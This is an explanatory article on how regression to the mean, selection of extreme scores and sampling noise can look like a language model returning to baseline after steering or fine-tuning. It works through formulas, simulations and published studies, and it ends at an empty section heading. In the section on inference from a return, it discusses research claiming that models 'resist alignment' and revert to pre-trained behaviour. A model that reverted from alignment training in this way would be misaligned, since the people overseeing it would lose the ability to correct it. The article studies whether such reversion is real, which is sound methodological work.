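# Regression to the mean and sampling noise mistaken for a return to baseline in evaluations of language models

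## How a score can move away and come back by chance

A measurement picked out for being unusually high or low tends to be less extreme when repeated, which is called regression to the mean. Researchers often change a language model's behaviour, measure it again later, and find it closer to where it began. Random variation in scores can produce the same pattern in a model that has not changed at all, but some researchers read the return as a sign that the original behaviour was still stored in the model.

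### Scores, and ways of moving them

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. An evaluation gives the model a set of questions or tasks, grades the answers and combines the grades into a score, such as the share of answers that were correct or the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Sampling temperature controls how often the model departs from the most likely token. At zero it always chooses the most likely token, but at higher settings it can give different answers to the same question. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. Reusing a seed repeats the same random choices, and changing it produces new ones. Seeds also affect training, where they determine things such as the order of the training examples.

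A perturbation is a deliberate change to a model or its input, and it can shift the model's score. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller dataset than the one it first learned from, which changes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity while it writes. Prompting changes only the text that the model receives. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) combined steering and prompting in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B toward irrelevant topics, a one-sentence instruction to get back on track when off topic raised the share of responses in which the model started over from 7.4% to 31.7%.

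### The inference from a return

A claim that a score returned to baseline depends on at least three measurements: a baseline score taken before the perturbation, a perturbed score taken just after it, and a follow-up score taken later, after more training or further down the same response.

In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, a model goes off topic and returns to the question within a single answer. They asked it how to calculate probability while steering it toward human body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again on probability. A separate judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. Without steering, the five models they tested had average scores of about 88 to 92 on the researchers' questions.

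With fine-tuning, a score takes longer to move away and come back. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models toward some behaviour and then fine-tuned them in reverse. They report that the models returned toward their pre-trained behaviour, and did so faster the more deeply the first round had aligned them. They call this elasticity and take it as evidence that models tend to keep their original distribution of behaviour and that alignment training may be superficial. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same kind of reversal in terms of two opposing forces, an external "Driving Force" from the training data and an internal "Rebound Force". In its experiments, the models quickly returned to baseline performance regardless of how many steps of forward fine-tuning came first.

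The inference that a behaviour came back because the disposition behind it was never removed takes two steps. The first is to conclude from the score's return that the model's behaviour also returned. The second is to conclude that the behaviour returned because something inside the model had kept the old tendency. Chance undermines the first step, and if that step fails, there is no return in behaviour for the second to explain.

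### A score is not the underlying rate

Suppose someone could run the same evaluation on the same model without end and average the results. The average is the model's underlying rate. Any single score is that rate plus an error:

$$x_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the score on occasion $t$, $\mu_t$ is the underlying rate at that time and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), a paper on evaluating models across languages and tasks, writes observed scores in this form. It attributes part of the error to randomness in how the model generates text, and for fine-tuned models the random shuffling of training examples may add to the variation. For a stored disposition, the return that matters is a movement of $\mu_t$, but researchers see only $x_t$.

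A score can be far from the true pass rate when an evaluation is small. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed a benchmark that gives coding agents at most three tries at a task under each condition. In their example, an agent with a 0.7 chance of passing each try passes all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. After a perfect score, its next three tries will probably look like a decline, even though its true chance of passing hasn't changed.

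In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two successive versions of a Llama model, ten times each at temperature 0.7 with set seeds, and compared the results with a single answer per question at temperature zero. Between the two versions, the single answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 329 questions. On 83 of those, about a quarter, the repeated answers showed no reliable change. The single answers also missed the change on 179 of the 425 questions where the repeated answers did show a reliable one. Some of the disagreement may come from the difference in temperature rather than from noise, since a model's most likely answer doesn't fully reflect its average performance. Still, one graded answer is a poor guide to whether a model's performance on a question has changed.

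### Three measurements of an unchanged model

The smallest possible study of a return measures a model three times, giving a baseline score B, a perturbed score P and a follow-up score F. In this example, the "perturbation" is empty and the model stays the same throughout. If the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, and no two scores tie, the six possible orders of the scores are equally likely.

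| What the record appears to show | Orders, lowest to highest | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The score moved, then moved further the same way | B P F, or F P B | 1 in 3 |
| The score moved, then came part of the way back | B F P, or P F B | 1 in 3 |
| The score moved, then came back past the baseline | F B P, or P B F | 1 in 3 |

If three measurements of an unchanged model differ only by chance, the second is the highest or lowest in four of the six possible orders, so the score will seem to move away and come back two times in three.

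Adding questions to the test makes the false movements smaller but not rarer. The two-in-three figure depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds for any amount of noise. A researcher who tracked twelve unrelated behaviours in an unchanged model, each with its own questions, should expect about eight of the scores to move away and come back.

The size of the apparent return is just as misleading. When the underlying rate stays the same but the score after the intervention (P) happens to be higher than the baseline score (B), P is on average as far above the underlying rate as B is below it. The follow-up score (F) is independent of both and averages the underlying rate, so its average is halfway between theirs. With 100 independent pass-or-fail questions and an underlying rate of 70%, the standard deviation of a score is about 4.6 points. Two scores then differ by about 5 points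 on average, and the follow-up undoes about half of that difference, which makes it look as if a modest effect of the intervention has half worn off.

The chance of an apparent return depends on how a return is defined. If a return means that the follow-up lies nearer to the baseline than the perturbed score did, an overshoot counts only when it is smaller than the original shift, and the chance falls to one in two. Ties between scores also lower the chance. For an agent with a 0.7 pass rate and three tries per measurement, the perturbed score is strictly the highest or strictly the lowest of the three scores only about 36% of the time.

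Suppose fine-tuning permanently moved the underlying rate from 20% to 80%. The perturbed and follow-up scores are then two measurements of the same 80% rate, and the second will be lower than the first half the time. Half of the studies of a permanent change will therefore show a partial return, but only of a few points. Noise of this size cannot move a score from 80% back to 20%. If the return is large and complete, sampling error in the three scores is a weak explanation, and any doubt must be about the second step of the inference.

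A longer series of scores tends to have more turning points, places where the score is higher or lower than both its neighbours. In a series of $n$ independent measurements, the expected number is $(2n-4)/3$. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé published a test based on such counts in 1874. Ten measurements of an unchanged model give more than five turning points on average, which could be mistaken for a behaviour that keeps returning. Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, are not measurements of an unchanged model, but their scores also fluctuate. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines the noise of a benchmark as the variability of its score during training, and finds that averaging over checkpoints improves predictions of how larger models will perform.

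### Galton's heights

Regression to the mean takes its name from Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), which compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples in all. Galton multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put the sexes on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent" height. On average, the children of tall couples were tall and those of short couples were short, but their heights were only two-thirds as far from the general mean as their mid-parents'.

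*Regression towards the mean* (Bland and Altman, 1994) illustrates the effect with the heights of parents and their children, which had the same mean, 68.2 inches. Couples whose mid-height was between 70 and 71 inches had children who averaged 69.5 inches. Children who were between 70 and 71 inches tall had parents who averaged 69.0 inches. A biological pull on each new generation toward the average could explain the first result but not the second, because no force acting on the children could have changed their parents' heights.

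Galton had seen this in his own table, where the mid-parent of an exceptional man deviated only one-third as much as the man did. Both fractions follow from a formula that Bland and Altman set out. If two measurements X and Y have standard deviations $s_X$ and $s_Y$ and a correlation $r$, the line that predicts Y from X has the slope

$$r\,\frac{s_Y}{s_X}$$

Predicting X from Y inverts the ratio of the standard deviations, so the two slopes multiply to $r^2$. For Galton's families the slopes are 2/3 and 1/3, so $r^2$ is 2/9 and the correlation is about 0.47. The slopes differ because the average of two parents' heights varies less than a single child's height. Unless the correlation is perfect, the predicted value is always fewer standard deviations from its mean than the value it was predicted from, which Bland and Altman call "a statistical, not a genetic phenomenon."

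Galton argued that regression happens because children inherit partly from remote ancestors, whose traits average out to the population average and so dilute the parents' unusual traits. He defined a "Type" as an ideal form toward which the children of parents who deviate from it tend to regress, and compared regression to a spring pulling against a weight.

### The regression fallacy

People tend to act when a measurement is at its worst, and the next one is usually better whatever they did. Crediting the action with the improvement is the regression fallacy. Senn (2011) illustrates it in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* with simulated blood pressures for 1,000 people measured twice, with no treatment and no change in the population. On the first occasion, 285 of them had high readings. If a clinic followed up only those people, their average would fall by more than 2 mmHg, and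 the follow-up data would leave out anyone whose pressure was normal the first time and high the second. Senn adds that if engineers choose road junctions for their bad accident records and then compare before with after, even a useless measure will appear to work.

The same fall occurs in real trials. Bland describes an eczema trial whose patients joined because they had gone to a doctor about their symptoms. Average symptom scores fell over the trial whether or not patients received the active treatment.

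In these cases the false cause is something a person did, but with language models it can be a supposed property of the model itself. For example, a researcher might see a refusal rate drop sharply after fine-tuning, measure again, find it partly recovered, and credit the recovery to a disposition that survived the training. This is the same mistake, but it is harder to catch because nobody can withhold a stored disposition from half the models the way a doctor can withhold a drug from half the patients.

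### Regression to the mean and restoring processes

A restoring process is a real mechanism that pushes behaviour back toward a level after something has displaced it. In the notation above, it acts on the underlying rate:

$$\mu_F - \mu_B = \varphi\,(\mu_P - \mu_B), \qquad 0 \le \varphi < 1$$

where $\varphi$ is the part of the shift that survives to the follow-up. Regression to the mean needs no such equation. The underlying rate can stay exactly where it was between the perturbed score and the follow-up, while the error that made the first of them extreme fails to repeat itself. It is a fact about which scores somebody picked. A restoring process is a fact about what the model does.

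Galton's spring analogy blurred the difference between a restoring process and a return by chance. Ji and colleagues use a similar analogy to explain elasticity. They invoke Hooke's law, which says that a spring's pull grows with its extension, and the size of a training dataset corresponds to the spring's stiffness. Theirs is a proper hypothesis about a restoring process, with a mechanism and a prediction. But a score that moves back after an extreme reading is not evidence of such a process, because chance alone can produce the same movement. A restoring process can be distinguished from chance by the average over all cases, selected or not, because only a restoring process moves that average. In Senn's simulation the average stayed the same, and only the selected patients seemed to improve. Both effects can also occur in the same data, in which case the score exaggerates a real return.

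Noise can produce a false return on its own, as in the three measurements of an untouched model, or together with selection, when a researcher tries many prompts, steering directions or checkpoints and follows up the one that moved the score most. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, note that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is greater and when researchers re-examine only a group chosen by its first value. Zhang and Long found a recent case in coding agents when they picked the combinations of agent and task that had scored high before the agents received extra written instructions, called skills. On the trials used for picking, the skills appeared to lower these agents' scores by 16.1 percentage points, but on trials held back from the picking the drop was 0.5 points. With noise alone, a follow-up after a lasting shift is as likely to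 land closer to the baseline as further from it. When a researcher chooses a perturbed score because it is extreme, its error probably points away from the baseline, so the follow-up will more often than not seem to come back.

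## What happens when the most extreme score is followed up

A researcher can work out in advance how far an extreme score should fall on a second test. The expected drop depends mainly on how much the candidates really differ and how noisy the test is.

### The expected second score

Suppose a researcher steers a model in several directions, called steering vectors, and scores each one by the share of responses that show some behaviour. These vectors are the selection pool, from which the researcher will pick one to follow up. Each vector gives the model its own underlying rate of the behaviour. Let $m$ be the mean of those rates, $s^2$ their variance and $e^2$ the variance of the error that a test adds.

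If the researcher tests every vector twice and the errors are independent, a vector's two scores have only its underlying rate in common. Their covariance is therefore $s^2$, while the scores in either round have variance $s^2+e^2$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of the line that predicts the second score from the first:

$$r=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

This slope is the reliability of the test, the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences. It is 1 for a test without error and 0 for a pool of vectors that all work equally well. A vector that scored $y$ the first time has an expected second score of

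$$E[Y_2\mid Y_1=y]=m+r\,(y-m)$$

so a fraction $1-r$ of its distance from the pool mean should disappear. The straight line is exact if the rates and the errors follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Otherwise it is the best straight-line approximation.

Psychologists use the same formula to estimate a person's true score from a test result. In an example from *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* (Schmukle, 2025), a person who scores 70 on a test with a mean of 50 and a reliability of 0.5 has an estimated true score of 60. The correction is necessary because scores are correlated with their own errors. Schmukle gives this correlation as $\sqrt{1-r}$, where $r$ is the reliability. Errors average zero over everyone who takes the test, but high scorers have on average been lucky, so selecting people by high scores selects partly for luck. At a reliability of 0.3, scores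 correlate 0.84 with the errors and only 0.55 with the true scores.

### The best of many

Researchers rarely follow up a vector at random. They take the one with the highest score, and the more vectors they try, the further ahead of the pool that score will be. Let $\sigma=\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, and let $k_K$ be the expected value of the largest of $K$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The winner's expected lead over the pool mean then splits into a real part and a part that a retest will remove:

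$$\underbrace{\sigma k_K}_{\text{measured lead}}=\underbrace{r\,\sigma k_K}_{\text{real}}+\underbrace{(1-r)\,\sigma k_K}_{\text{error}}$$

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) prove a version of this result for language models that rewrite their own instructions. They point out that animal breeders have long used the same equation to predict how much of the chosen parents' advantage their offspring will keep.

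Suppose sixteen steering vectors have underlying rates that average 30%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a researcher tests each vector on 100 responses. A rate near 30% then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/100}$, or about 4.6 points. The reliability is 9/(9 + 21) = 0.30, and the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. The highest score should be about 1.77 × 5.5 = 9.7 points above the average, but only 2.9 of those points reflect a real difference. The researcher would therefore measure a rate of about 39.7% for the top vector, then about 32.9% on an identical retest.

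Here the follow-up score will be below 39.7% about nine times in ten, whereas in the earlier case of a lasting shift without selection, it was as likely to rise as to fall.

Larger tests change both parts of the lead:

| Responses per vector | Reliability | Winner's measured lead (points) | Real | Vanishes on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 17.0 | 1.6 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 9.7 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
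| 400 | 0.63 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 900 | 0.79 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

When each vector is tested on more responses, the winner's measured lead is smaller, but the winner is actually better. A small pilot study will therefore tend to produce both the largest measured effect and the largest apparent return to baseline. Testing 100 vectors instead of 16, still on 100 responses each, raises the measured lead to 13.7 points and the part that disappears on retesting to 9.6 points, but the real share of the lead stays at 30%.

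The formula describes an average over pools like this one, and it can be far off for a particular case. If fifteen of the vectors did nothing and the sixteenth really added 20 points, the sixteenth would score highest almost every time and lose very little on retest. Yet the formula, applied to that pool's variance, would predict that its lead would fall by nearly half. So when a pool contains one outstanding case, its ranking first out of sixteen is a weak reason to doubt it.

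Decision analysts call this problem the optimizer's curse, a term from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). Smith and Winkler showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value and takes that estimate at face value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, and this still held after *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results. As a remedy, they proposed Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate toward what the analyst expected beforehand, much as the formula above pulls a score toward the pool mean.

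The older name for this effect, the winner's curse, comes from auctions. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) retells the case of Atlantic Richfield, an oil company that usually found less oil than it expected on the sites where it had outbid its rivals. All the bidders on a site were estimating the same quantity of oil, so any difference between their estimates, including the winner's lead over the average, was error.

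### The mean that scores fall toward

These formulas do not include the baseline. Scores regress toward the mean of the selection pool, and how this looks to a researcher comparing them with the baseline depends on where the baseline is.

The winning vector scored 39.7% on the first test and about 32.9% on the second, a fall of about 6.8 points. The apparent recovery depends on the unsteered model's rate. If that rate was also 30%, steering did nothing on average, and the fall looks like a 70% recovery from an apparent gain of 9.7 points. If it was 10%, the vectors added 20 points on average, and the same fall undoes only 23% of an apparent gain of 29.7 points. If it was 35%, the vectors suppressed the behaviour on average, but the winner seemed to raise it by 4.7 points. The retest then lands below the baseline, as though the model had overcorrected.

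In general, let $L$ be the winner's measured lead over the pool and $D$ the average shift of the pool away from the baseline, in the same direction. Selection then undoes, on average, this fraction of the apparent shift:

$$\frac{(1-r)\,L}{D+L}$$

The fraction is $1-r$ when $D$ is zero, and it falls as $D$ grows. Regression to the mean can therefore look like a nearly complete return only when the perturbation had little average effect and the test was very unreliable. It cannot explain the full return of a large shift shared by the whole pool, and neither can sampling error without selection.

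A reader needs the pool mean to apply the formula, but a paper that describes only its most effective vector or prompt doesn't report it. Medical researchers have the same problem when they see only the patients who came to a clinic. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, try a range of plausible population means and work out for which of them a treatment effect is still likely. A reader of a steering paper could do roughly the same by hand.

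Cases from different pools regress toward different means even when they start from the same score. Shiffrin and colleagues illustrate this with Lord's paradox, published by the statistician Frederic Lord in 1967. In his imaginary school, the average weight of the boys and the average weight of the girls both stay the same over a year. If a boy and a girl weigh the same in autumn, he is light for a boy and she is heavy for a girl, so by summer he will on average have gained weight and she will have lost some. One of Lord's two fictional statisticians concludes that the year affected the sexes differently. Like Lord, Shiffrin and colleagues think this conclusion is absurd, though several respected statisticians have since defended it.

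Steering experiments can produce the same puzzle. Suppose vectors built to induce a behaviour produce it 40% of the time on average, while random vectors used as a control produce it 30% of the time. One vector from each group scores 45%, and the reliability is 0.3 within both groups. On retest, the purpose-built vector should score about 41.5% and the random one about 34.5%. The random vector is expected to drop further because its group has a lower average, but the larger drop could be mistaken for evidence that the model resists random disturbances better than targeted ones.

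ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. When Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure to build a new test set, ImageNet-v2, image classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the drop to a failure to account for regression to the mean when the new test set was built, rather than to years of competition having tuned the classifiers to the old one.

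Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agree that a label fits a photograph, because classifiers do better on photographs with a high frequency. But they estimated each frequency from about ten annotators. Their new photographs came from Flickr, and the makers of ImageNet had already removed doubtful pictures, so typical frequencies were probably lower in the Flickr pool. A reading of 75% was therefore likely to be too high for a Flickr photograph and too low for one from ImageNet, so photographs with the same measured frequency tended to differ in their true frequency.

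Engstrom and colleagues showed every ImageNet-v2 photograph, and a sample from ImageNet, to 40 new annotators. ImageNet-v2's average selection frequency had been 2 points higher than ImageNet's in the original annotations, but it was almost 5 points lower in the new ones, at 80.7% against 85.2%. After they corrected for the bias, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. They also reran the original matching with five annotators per photograph instead of ten, and the accuracy gap widened from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was causing it.

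They compare the matching to flipping coins. If someone flips many fair coins ten times each, a few will land heads every time, just like coins rigged to land heads. Flipping each coin ten more times will reveal the difference, which the existing flips cannot show. For the same reason, the score used to select a vector cannot also be an unbiased measure of the vector's effect.

### Where selection enters

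Researchers usually select lucky scores without meaning to, while preparing for what they think of as the experiment. Someone who wants to study recovery needs a perturbation that works, so they try several prompts and keep the one that changed the behaviour most. They steer at different layers (the successive stages of a model's computation) and continue with the most responsive one. They may also train with several random seeds and study the run that changed most, or choose the checkpoint where a behaviour peaked during training.

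Testing sixteen vectors at each of twenty layers gives 320 combinations, for which $k_K$ is about 2.9. This is an upper limit because the same vector probably has similar effects at neighbouring layers, and similar candidates give fewer chances for an outlier than independent ones.

What counts as error depends on what the follow-up repeats. Suppose a researcher picks the fine-tuning run with the largest shift out of ten seeds. Testing that model again repeats only the evaluation, so the seed's effect on the weights remains. Training a new model with a new seed also varies the randomness in training, so the shift will shrink further on average.

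Selection among test questions can be the most misleading, because a question's score often rests on a single answer. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.8, and fine-tuning has no effect. The model will be right before fine-tuning and wrong after it on 16% of the questions. If a researcher labels these questions "broken" by fine-tuning and asks them a third time, the model will get 80% of them right. Although the model lost no knowledge, the researcher could report that it recovered 80% of what it had lost.

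Regression to the mean can occur even with a single candidate if the researcher follows up only when the result looks promising. Hu and Tang give an example in which a change does harm equal to one standard deviation of the measurement error. In the steering example, this would mean a vector that lowers the rate by 4.6 points, measured with an error of 4.6 points. About one test in six will show an increase instead. In those tests the score is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average, or 7 points, so the vector seems to raise the rate by 2.4 points. Later tests will on average put the rate 4.6 points below the baseline. The score therefore appears to rise and then fall past the baseline, even though the vector has the same effect every time.

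Researchers in genetics are also tempted to follow up the results at the top of the list, because they can measure the activity of thousands of genes at once but check only some of the results by a second method. *A methodology for global validation of microarray experiments* attributes the lower precision and accuracy of this strategy to regression to the mean.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

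Hu and Tang measured the size of this effect in real language models. They studied loops in which a model tries to improve its own instruction. In each round, the model receives the current instruction and four questions it answered wrongly, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on a small selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Most of the runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). For each task, they set aside 600 items that the loop never used for selection, which gave them a close estimate of how well each instruction really worked.

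After the first round, most rewrites performed worse than the instruction they were meant to replace. Only 4 to 39% improved on it, depending on the model and task. With so few real improvements, a small test will often pick a rewrite that scored well by chance over one that is actually better.

To measure how much of a winner's lead was real, Hu and Tang split the held-out items in two, chose the best rewrite of each round on one part and measured its lead on the other. They repeated this over 200 random splits. When the part used for choosing had 16 items, the winner kept between 1 and 51% of its measured lead over the other rewrites, across nine combinations of model, task and software. A formula that assumes normal distributions predicted the share kept with an average error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034. The normal version overestimated the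 share where effects had heavy tails, and in these data the extreme cases were mostly disastrous rewrites. A few disastrous rewrites increase a pool's variance, and so its calculated reliability, without making the good candidates easier to tell apart.

All four rewrites also share one source of error. The loop compares them with the same current instruction on the same items, so if that instruction happened to score badly, all four will look like improvements. This does not change which rewrite scores highest, but it does change how large the winner's gain appears. Steering experiments have the same weakness when they compare every vector with a single noisy baseline.

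In a pre-registered study, Hu and Tang ran eight loops per selection-set size in four model-task combinations. With 16 selection items, the final instruction's score on those items exceeded its held-out accuracy by an average of 13 to 20 points, depending on the combination. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the combinations and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, on Banking77.

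The smaller model's results with 16 items show how differently a retest can turn out. On Banking77, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it had started, a difference well within the noise. Retesting the final instructions on new questions would erase the whole improvement, which would look like a complete return to baseline even though the model's accuracy had hardly changed. On TREC, the loops' scores overstated accuracy by even more, about 17 points, but there was also a real gain of 13.7 points. A retest there would remove much of the apparent improvement and still leave the model far above its baseline.

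The excess builds up when a loop keeps reusing the same items. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20, after allowing for the starting instruction's luck on those items. It grew more slowly than repeated independent selection would suggest. Changes accepted later in a run overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that the formula gives for fresh items. Hu and Tang suggest that this may be due to what they call lock-in, where once a loop accepts a lucky instruction, later ones have to beat its inflated score. They did not isolate this mechanism from other explanations.

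They also found the problem outside their own loops when they tested GEPA, a published program that improves prompts by having a model reflect on its failures. With 16 validation items, the gain measured on those items was 38.8 points on TREC, where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77, where the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, the measured gain was 6.2 points for a prompt that was actually 0.9 points worse. A researcher who looked only at the scores GEPA uses to select prompts would have believed these inflated gains. The results don't undermine the gains published in the paper that introduced GEPA, which were measured on separate test sets.

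The simplest check in the study was to score the starting and the current instruction on 64 items the loop had not used for selection. For loops with 16 selection items, this removed the average bias, which had been 10.8 points. But a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, which is about as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. The split-sample designs described later also rely on items that were not used for selection.

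These experiments changed only the instructions, and the models answered without randomly sampling tokens. If the real differences between candidates stay the same, Hu and Tang expect the curse to be larger when answers vary from run to run, as they do in most steering studies.

### Peaks in a training run

When a model's accuracy peaks during fine-tuning and then falls, researchers may conclude that the model learned something and then lost it. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested how meaningful such peaks are. They examined 75 completed fine-tuning runs in 24 configurations, using models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on mathematics and common-sense questions. Each run had between 10 and 31 checkpoints, and in the median run the best and worst checkpoints were 3.5 points apart.

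For each run, they split the test questions into two halves, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They averaged the results over 200 random splits, using each half in turn to pick the checkpoint. On the half used for picking, the best checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.80). On the other half, it was ahead by 0.05 points (−0.22 to 0.34). Nearly all of the apparent decline from the peak to the end of training therefore came from choosing the peak on the same questions used to measure it.

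The comparison is fair because both halves test the same checkpoint, with no training in between that could have restored an earlier behaviour. The average hides variation between runs, and some runs may have had a real peak that this method was too noisy to find. The effect is also small. Chang and colleagues used halves of at least 250 questions, and selection produced a false decline of about 1.3 points on average. If a score falls ten points from its peak on a test of that size, choosing the best checkpoint is unlikely to be the main reason.

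## Where the random variation in a model's score comes from

The error in a score, such as the 4.6 points for 100 responses at a rate near 30%, has several sources. Asking more questions, collecting more answers to each question and training more models each reduce the error from a different source.

### Questions and answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions once each. Another 100 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score, because some questions are harder than others. This variation is question noise. The same 100 questions can also give a different score on a second attempt, because the model may answer them differently, and this is prediction noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates the two with the law of total variance. If $A$ is the grade of one answer to a randomly drawn question $x$, then

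$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big(E[A\mid x]\big)}_{\text{question noise}}+\underbrace{E_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(A\mid x)\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

For pass-or-fail grades, let $p_i$ be the model's chance of passing question $i$ and $\bar p$ the average of the $p_i$. The question term is the variance of the $p_i$, the prediction term is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the two always add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$.

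For example, a model might have a 90% chance of passing each question in one half of a test and a 50% chance in the other half. Its underlying rate is 70% and its total variance is 0.21, of which 0.04 is question noise and 0.17 is prediction noise. A model that always passes 70% of the questions and always fails the rest has the same rate and total variance, but all of its variance is question noise. Rerunning the same test could change only the first model's score.

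Studies of a return to baseline often use the same questions for the baseline, perturbed and follow-up scores. An unusually easy set of questions then raises all three scores, so most of the question noise cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from another. Some remains because a perturbation affects some questions more than others. Prediction noise doesn't cancel, because the model generates new answers each time and the difference between two scores contains the noise from both.

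Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. When two similar models answered the same questions, prediction noise usually contributed more to the difference between their scores than question noise did. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to predictions. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 software tasks, the ratio was about one sixth. Averaging several answers per question can therefore make such comparisons much more precise. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that score about 50% need to differ by 11 points for statistical significance if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Accounting for this lowers the threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers per question lowers it further, to between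 2 and 4.

Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb for tests with one answer per question, the difference between two scores on the same $n$ questions has a standard error of about $\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}$, roughly that of a single score. With 100 questions and an average score of 70%, this is 4.6 points, compared with 6.5 for two independent sets of questions. So chance changes in an unchanged model's score would be about 30% smaller if it answered the same questions each time. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the proportions could differ for refusals or steered behaviour.

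Prediction noise can also look like a real difference between questions. If a researcher tests an unchanged model twice, with five answers per question each time, many questions will have different averages in the two tests. An average of $K$ answers contains $1/K$ of the prediction variance, and a researcher has to subtract this before concluding that a perturbation affected some questions more than others. When Wang left out this correction on MATH500 data with five answers per question, the estimates of question noise between two models were typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

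### Adding training runs

Training also involves chance. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes $S$ models with the same data and settings but different random seeds, and each one answers the same $n$ questions $K$ times. The variance of the overall average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{qt}^2}{nS}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{nKS}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is question noise, $\sigma_p^2$ is prediction noise and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance between training runs in their overall level. The term with $\sigma_{qt}^2$ is there because a new seed can also change which questions a model gets right. More questions reduce every term except $\sigma_t^2/S$. More answers per question reduce only the prediction term, and more training runs reduce everything except the question term.

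The table applies the formula to the model with pass rates of 90% and 50%, assuming a standard deviation of 4 points between training runs and $\sigma_{qt}^2 = 0$. It gives each source's contribution to the standard deviation of the average, in points. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, so the contributions themselves don't add up to it.

| Design | Responses | Questions | Predictions | Training runs | Total |
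|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 answer, 1 run | 100 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 100 questions, 20 answers, 1 run | 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 2,000 questions, 1 answer, 1 run | 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 questions, 4 answers, 5 runs | 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The last three designs use the same number of responses, but only the one with five training runs brings the total error well below 4 points. Every response from a single fine-tuned model is affected by the same luck in training. If that luck raised the model's rate by 4 points, the average of a million responses would still overestimate the fine-tuning recipe's usual rate by 4 points. The problem can't be detected from those responses, because the spread between training runs can't be estimated from one run. An error bar based on 2,000 responses may therefore be far too narrow for the recipe, even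 if it is correct for that model.

Wang points out that individual answers give a much better estimate of prediction noise than a handful of total scores. In an example with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the five totals has about 500 times the variance of one that averages the spread within each question. The per-question method assumes that the noise is independent from one question to the next. A training seed can raise or lower the results on many questions together, so the method does not work for seed variance, and the researcher has to compare whole training runs.

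If someone steers a fixed model, stops, and tests it again, variation between training seeds doesn't affect the comparison, but another round of fine-tuning before the follow-up test would add some. A claim that the effects of a kind of fine-tuning generally wear off needs evidence from more than one training run.

### How much the seed changes a score

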